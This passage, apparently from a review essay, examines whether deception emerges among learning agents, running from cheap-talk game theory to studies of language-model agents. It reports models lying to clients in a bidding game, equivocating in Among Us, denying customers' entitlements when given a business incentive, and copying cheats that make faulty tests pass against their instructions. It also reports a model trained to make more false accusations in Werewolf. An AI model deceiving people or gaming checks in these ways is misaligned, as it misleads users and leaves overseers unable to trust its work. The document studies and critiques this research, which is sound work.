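Economists call such messages cheap talk. As *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* explains, sending them does not lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and they need not be true. The standard theory comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its best-known example, the sender sees a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to $\theta$, while the sender wants the action to be $\theta + b$. Both sides know the bias $b$, which measures the conflict between them.

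The sender cannot report $\theta$ exactly, because a receiver that believed the report would give it a reason to exaggerate. In equilibrium it reveals only which of several intervals contains $\theta$. The number of intervals, $N$, must satisfy

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

With $b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. Each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one before, so they run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. With $b = 0.01$ there can be up to seven intervals, and when $b$ is 0.25 or more the messages carry no information.

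Here, unlike in the bush game, conflict makes messages vague rather than false. The receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it, so on average it isn't misled. Hostile senders in the bush game could lie successfully because the receiver didn't know whose side they were on. An experiment with a single, fixed, known conflict of interest should therefore produce more vagueness than lying. To give lies a chance of lasting, a designer needs senders whose interests differ from one another or change from one occasion to the next.

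A sender can still conceal information by being vague. In an example from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, sender and receiver disagree about the best act in two of three states. If the sender distinguished these two states, the receiver would choose the act that gives it a reward of 10 and the sender only 2. By using the same message for both, the sender leads the receiver to choose a compromise act that gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10. The message isn't false, but the sender gains by withholding information the receiver could have used.

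### What learners do as conflict grows

These results describe equilibria, which learning agents may never reach. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks in a version of the game played on a circle. The sender and receiver want the action to land at different points on the circle, and the distance between these points determines how much their interests conflict. The agents communicated more when their interests agreed more, but they also learned to communicate under partial conflict, contrary to what earlier negotiation experiments had suggested. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, since responding to messages can leave the receiver worse off.

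*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) used simpler learners in a game closer to Crawford and Sobel's, with six states, six messages and eleven actions. It ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, to represent a large population of strangers. Most runs ended at or very near an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias increased. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium was to ignore the messages.

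One variant gave a result that looks more like lasting deception. When low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan write that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver when in theory it shouldn't be able to. They say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that ties between equally good actions may be responsible. The result deserves a follow-up because a receiver at an exact equilibrium can't earn less than it would by ignoring the sender.

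In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the sender learn from reward, while the receiver always knew the sender's current policy and gave the best response. They proved that learning cannot settle on any equilibrium once the bias exceeds a small threshold. In simulations with 21 states and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender used the same message for many high states and kept exaggerating the lower ones. It sent the message for a higher state, the receiver adjusted, and the sender exaggerated again.

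The agents in Calvano and colleagues' simulations did not settle into an equilibrium, yet both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the theory's cap on the number of intervals "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", but the cap applies only to agents that reach an equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's agents did settle, perhaps because random exploration faded away in their simulations but not in Calvano and colleagues'.

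Although the constant exaggeration resembles an arms race, the receiver always knew how far to discount it. A primate has to learn this from experience, so each new exaggeration can work until the primate learns to discount it. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender, messages would become more extreme and convey less information, but they haven't tested this.

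Language models given the same task behave differently. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models the state, the bias and the payoffs, then asked for a message. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias rather than being vague. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the four positive biases, while the most informative equilibria ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. The exaggeration gains the sender nothing if the receiver knows the bias and subtracts it, but a receiver that took the number at face value would be deceived into doing exactly what the sender wanted. These models did not learn from the game's payoffs, so this behavior came from earlier training.

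### Letting motives evolve

A designer can avoid choosing the reward directly by letting it evolve. For example, each agent could inherit weights on food, company and a partner's gain, then learn during its lifetime to maximize the weighted total. Agents that did better by some separate measure of success would leave more offspring, so the weights would change over generations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite work that evolved mixtures of incentives in this way, though that work aimed to produce cooperation. They favor a compromise in which some mechanisms emerge and engineers build in others, such as curiosity.

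Evolving the reward would reproduce the loose link between motives and reproductive success. Agents might then remain loyal to a partner even when cheating would benefit them, or keep deceiving others after deception stopped being useful. But someone still has to choose the measure of success. Even in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, which had no explicit score, the designers decided how much feeding prolonged an infant's life.

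Agents can also reward one another. In the methods that Chelărescu reviews, an agent's reward is the sum of what it receives from the environment and from other agents. This is a little like grooming, which gives pleasure to a partner whose support the groomer may need. It also creates a new way to deceive, because an agent could reward a rival for behaviour that harms the rival in the long run. Chelărescu warns of this risk but notes that most experiments use agents with identical or very similar policies, which gives them little opportunity to deceive each other. In one of the reviewed studies, gifts worked best when they were deducted from the giver's own reward. This might also limit manipulation, because an agent would lose reward by manipulating a rival.

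A defender of designed rewards could reply that every experiment has to fix its payoffs, as models in theoretical biology do. *Explaining costly religious practices* points out that payoffs in signalling models can stand for fitness, utility or anything else that predicts what the players will do, and that the payoff structure determines which outcomes are stable. On this view, an experiment becomes informative when the designer varies the payoffs and records where deception starts and stops.

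*Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) shows how much such variation can reveal. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated random signalling games with three states and three acts, 1,500 for each level of agreement between the two players' preferences. They then searched each game for an equilibrium in which signals carried information that the receiver used. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with agreement, and was small but above zero when the players ranked the acts in opposite order in every state. A researcher who studied a single hand-picked game could have concluded that total conflict always prevents communication, or that it doesn't always, depending on the game. The study did not measure lying, but the same method would work for it.

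The reply is convincing for rewards of food or points. A researcher could learn far more by varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 than from a single setting, although applying the results to primates would still require an estimate of how far primates' interests conflict. The reply is less convincing for a bonus for inducing false beliefs, because varying the bonus mostly shows how much deception a given reward produces. The setting most relevant to primates is a bonus of zero, at which Aitchison and colleagues' red soldiers did not learn to deceive.

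## Agents that begin as language models trained on human text

Unlike Aitchison and colleagues' soldiers, which had to learn everything from the game, agents built on language models start with what they learned from human text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, a stage known as pretraining. That writing includes many lies, advice on lying, and stories about people who were caught. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and be honest. If such an agent misleads a rival, it may have learned to do so through competition or during its earlier training.

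A young baboon also inherits a brain shaped by selection, perhaps with some readiness to hide food from others, but its ancestors lived in the kind of group that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is about. A language model inherits its habits from people, who already had language and are themselves products of primate evolution. The hypothesis was meant to explain why primates deceive, so a model that repeats human lies adds little independent evidence for it.

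### Recalled, selected or invented

Pretraining makes deception more common mainly by making it easier to learn. Each move in the hypothetical six-move trick had a probability of 0.1, so the whole trick occurred about once in a million attempts. If human text had already raised each probability to 0.5, the trick would occur about once in 64 attempts. Reward would then only have to reinforce a trick the model already knew, whereas a network with random weights would have to discover it. A language model may even lie without that reward if the prompt describes a situation in which people often lie.

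However, a victim built on a language model has learned from the same text and may distrust an offer that sounds too good to be true. Training for honesty also makes lies less likely. Agents' initial behavior therefore differs from model to model, and an experimenter has to measure it before claiming that any behavior emerged from multi-agent training.

### The Bidding Arena

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) claims that deception arises spontaneously when language-model agents compete and revise their strategies. In its simulation, the Bidding Arena, two agents bid for a contract in one of 50 scenarios. Each bidder can see its true costs and limits, but the client, another language model, can see only what the bidders write. In one scenario, the client has 5,000 dollars and needs a website within 14 days. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can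 meet the deadline but charges at least 6,500 dollars. An auditing model with access to the bidders' true costs and limits counts their false claims.

After a session, the agent receives the result, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. Its weights do not change. The table shows what happened when the instructions neither permitted nor prohibited lying. A session counts as deceptive if it contains at least one false claim.

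| Model | Deceptive sessions before | Deceptive sessions after | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 94% | 8% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 92% | 4% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% | 92% | 2% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 6% | 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86% | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% | 96% | 4% | 36% |

The models deceived in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had revised anything, which left little room for deception to emerge. Suppose the chance of seeing deception after revision is 0.98 if competition within lasting groups is enough to produce it and 0.88 if it is not (both numbers are invented). Observing deception then raises the probability that such competition is enough only from 0.50 to 0.53.

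Wins rose far more than deception did, and DeepSeek, which had the largest increase in deceptive sessions, had the smallest increase in wins. The revised instructions may have improved the bids in other ways, for example by making them address the client's requirements more directly.

The client's instructions require it to name a winner, but before revision the two bidders' win rates add up to only 4% to 12%, and Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the other sessions. If the client always chose one of two equally good bidders, each would win half the time. None of the six models won that often, even after revision.

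A smaller experiment, with three models and ten scenarios, gave agents different advice before they revised their instructions. In the honesty-guided condition, agents were advised not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini then won every contract. False claims appeared in about 40% of turns, compared with 82% for Gemini after revision without such advice. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, although they counted false claims, not effort. The agents apparently told more lies in fewer turns, so this condition does not show how well an honest bidder would do.

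Ying and colleagues also argue that deception transfers better to new situations. They took strategies revised in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract when advised to deceive, while Qwen won about two thirds when guided toward honesty. The gap for Qwen is three scenarios out of nine, and the honesty-guided agents still lied.

The evidence that the agents deceived on purpose is stronger. In the reflections they wrote after revision without advice, Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the agents identified every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. The models were not just confused about their own deadlines, but they could still have been choosing deliberately among habits they learned from human text.

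### Is the deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means that once nearly everyone in a population uses the strategy, no rare alternative can spread. Let $W(x, y)$ be the payoff to an individual using strategy $x$ against one using $y$. Deception $D$ is stable if, for every alternative $T$,

$$W(D,D) > W(T,D), \quad \text{or} \quad W(D,D) = W(T,D) \ \text{and} \ W(D,T) > W(T,T)$$

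To test this, an experimenter would fill a population with deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones, and let the more successful strategies leave more copies. The Bidding Arena has no reproducing population. Only one of its two bidders revises its instructions, and only once, so the experiment shows whether a revised bidder beats an unrevised one. Nobody measured how an honest bidder fares among revised deceivers.

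The client also has no memory of past bidders. It judges each contract only from the current transcript and never learns whether the winner delivered on time, so the warning about a ruined reputation was false in this environment. The client is instructed to consider whether each bidder "explicitly promise[d]" to meet the requirements, which favors a bidder that promises too much. A client that remembered missed deadlines might stop believing such promises, and deception might stop winning contracts. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, after one round of reflection, these models keep deceiving a client with no memory of past bidders.

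### Vagueness in Among Us

Language models do not always favor outright lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2. In the game, a few impostors secretly kill crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and identify the killers. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk, then vote on whom to eject.

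The researchers used another language model to classify deceptive statements. It labelled 91.2% of them as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being strictly false. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, 0.7% were concealment, and the rest could not be classified. No type of deception predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents have more chances to speak.

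Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages direct falsehoods but leaves vague speech unpunished. If so, a model's earlier training affects how it deceives as well as how often. But they tested only one model, and the classifier also found equivocation among crewmates, who have no murders to hide. A crewmate can honestly say "I didn't really see what happened", even if the same words may be evasive from an impostor, so the 91.2% probably includes some ordinary vagueness.

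These agents did not learn from winning or losing, so the games show which habits the model brought to the role of impostor, but not whether equivocation would spread or disappear if reward could change the weights.

### Lying when told to and lying when it helps

A model's ability to lie on request is a poor guide to whether it will lie for its own side's benefit. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates the two by having 18 models act as customer-service agents. In each scored case, the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund, that the company would rather not give. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed and score only the cases it gets right, so a later denial is unlikely to come from ignorance.

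Each model then faces three conditions. In the control, nothing gives it a reason to lie. In the incentive condition, a private instruction describes a business goal that conflicts with the customer's claim but doesn't mention lying. In the instructed condition, the model is told to deny the claim and invent a reason. The table gives the share of conversations in which five of the models lied. The last two columns are for customers who start with little trust in the agent.

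| Model | Control | Incentive only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1% | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the average was about 24% with only an incentive and 69% with an instruction. An experiment that tells its agents to deceive therefore mostly measures ability and obedience. MiniMax and DeepSeek have almost the same rate in the last column, but DeepSeek lied far more often when it had only an incentive.

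The differences between models matter most for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same customers, rules and business goal, yet one never lied and the other lied in more than half of its conversations. Since both had the same incentive, the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their earlier training. A researcher who had tested only one of them could have concluded that conflicting interests never produce lies, or that they usually do.

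The study calls lies in the incentive condition "emergent" only in the sense that nobody asked for them. The agents read about a business goal and received no reward for achieving it, so no learning took place. In the sense that matters for primate evolution, deception emerges only if it becomes more common because it succeeds.

### When cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a mistake that made every correct program fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the problem, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer that would pass the test.

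In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Behaviour again varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

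Copying a cheat is not tactical deception, because it need not mislead anyone. In Vaid's experiments, the cheats were in a file that teammates could read, and the researchers checked whether code passed a faulty test, not whether anyone came to believe something false. The test itself could not be deceived, because a program that compares two numbers has no expectations to exploit. The reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so they were not well disguised either.

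In a study of deception, if one agent in a group of a hundred recalls a trick and the other 99 copy it from a shared record, the group provides only one case of deception arising. Researchers should therefore record the first deception in each group separately from later ones, and run some groups in which agents cannot read about one another's tricks.

### Training language models to compete

Stronger evidence would come from studies that reward language models for beating one another and measure deception before and after the training, but few do both. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection by the majority. One was Werewolves, where secret killers are hidden among villagers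 who vote each day on whom to execute.

The model first learned to imitate winning play by three stronger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for wins and penalized it for losses. During this stage it controlled one player. Its teammates were fixed copies of the imitation-trained model, and the opposing team was another fixed model, Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how the model played on the hidden side in the three training games and three new ones.

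| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches that accuse a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches that state a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Wins against the training opponent | 46% | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Wins against a new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% | 36% |

The model learned to tell known falsehoods less often and make false accusations more often, probably because other players can check a claim about the game but cannot easily disprove a suspicion. Whiten and Byrne's catalogue has a category for such accusations, deflecting the target on to a fall guy. In this experiment, unlike in the Bidding Arena, reward changed the model's weights, and its deception changed with them.

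But the model already accused innocent players in 17% of its speeches before this training, so reward may only have reinforced a tactic it already used. He et al. note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more frequent. The hidden side's gains also disappeared against a new opponent, so the model seems to have learned what fools Gemma rather than how to read opponents in general.

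The study could not show an arms race, because the opponent never learned. The researchers also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams, but after about 90 updates its messages grew until they hit the length limit. The games' rules also reward deception, since the hidden side wins by staying hidden.

A model that already knows many tricks may also fail to learn which of them win games, because winning and losing can be too crude a signal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained agents on six such games and found that rewarding only the final result did not reliably improve play. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38.

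In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience instead. Simulated readers chose between two versions of a message, such as a sales pitch or a social media post, and training made the model more likely to produce the version they preferred. The table shows how often the messages contained false or misleading claims before and after the more elaborate of their two training methods, which also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

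| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell on the same task. The two models' rates started far apart and ended close together, which would be expected if the audience's preferences were replacing the models' earlier habits. This is only weak evidence, because the sales results show no such convergence. The results also don't show whether the added falsehoods would have kept working, since the readers never learned to be more suspicious.

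In the customer-service study, rewards did not clearly make lying more common. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of conversations when it had an incentive. After training that favored the company's preferred outcome, it lied in 50% to 53%, depending on the method. One method that favored the customer's outcome reduced the rate to 40%. The training was brief, and the untrained model rarely achieved the company's preferred outcome, which left few successes to reinforce. The results in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* therefore do not rule out that longer training would increase lying.

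### Separating inheritance from emergence

The best control would be a language model that had never read about deception. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that such an experiment is possible, though on a different subject. It compares models pretrained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text that discusses AI systems. The models trained without that text behaved badly less often. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, though it made up only about 1% of the training data.

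Filtering out human deception would be much harder. Lies appear in novels, history, court reports and ordinary conversation, often with no word that marks them as lies. A filter strict enough to catch them would also remove much of the text from which a model could learn about people's beliefs and motives. The filtered model might then deceive less because it understood people less well. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained with the same amount of similar but harmless text removed, and tests of whether both models could still follow what someone else knows.

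If the filtered model began honestly and learned to deceive under competition, inheritance from human text could not fully explain the deception. If it reached the same level of deception as an ordinary model but took longer, pretraining would have given the ordinary model a head start. If it never deceived while the ordinary model did, the ordinary model's deception would probably depend on its pretraining text.

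Agents without language would be an easier control. The Bidding Arena would be easy to convert, because many of its claims are about prices and deadlines. Each bidder could be a small network that starts with random weights and announces two numbers, and the client could learn from what the winner later delivers. Such a bidder would not have learned any lies from human text. Its numbers would be random at first, so the researcher should count only false claims that favor the bidder and that the client acts on. The client would also need some early practice with honest bidders, or it might never learn that the numbers mean anything.

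With either control, the researcher should compare changes, not final levels. Let $D$ be the rate of deception, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. Let $C$ stand for the competitive game and $N$ for a version in which both bidders earn the same whichever one the client picks. The part of the change due to competition is

$$E = \left(D_1^C - D_0^C\right) - \left(D_1^N - D_0^N\right)$$

Suppose deception rises from 10% to 40% in the competitive game and from 10% to 15% in the other. Then $E$ is 25 percentage points, and the remaining 5 points come from something else, such as practice at the task. A model that starts at 88% can rise by at most 12 points, so the test would work best with models that start out honest, such as those that never lied to customers for an incentive.

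Measuring deception by counting false statements would miss the vague talk in Among Us and most of the false accusations in Werewolves. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the number of falsehoods correlated at 0.61 with human ratings of deception, while a measure called belief misalignment correlated at 0.79. An experimenter can ask the victim what it believes before and after each message, and check whether the message moved its beliefs away from the truth in a way that helped the sender. The same check works for agents without language if the experimenter infers the victim's expectations from its choices.
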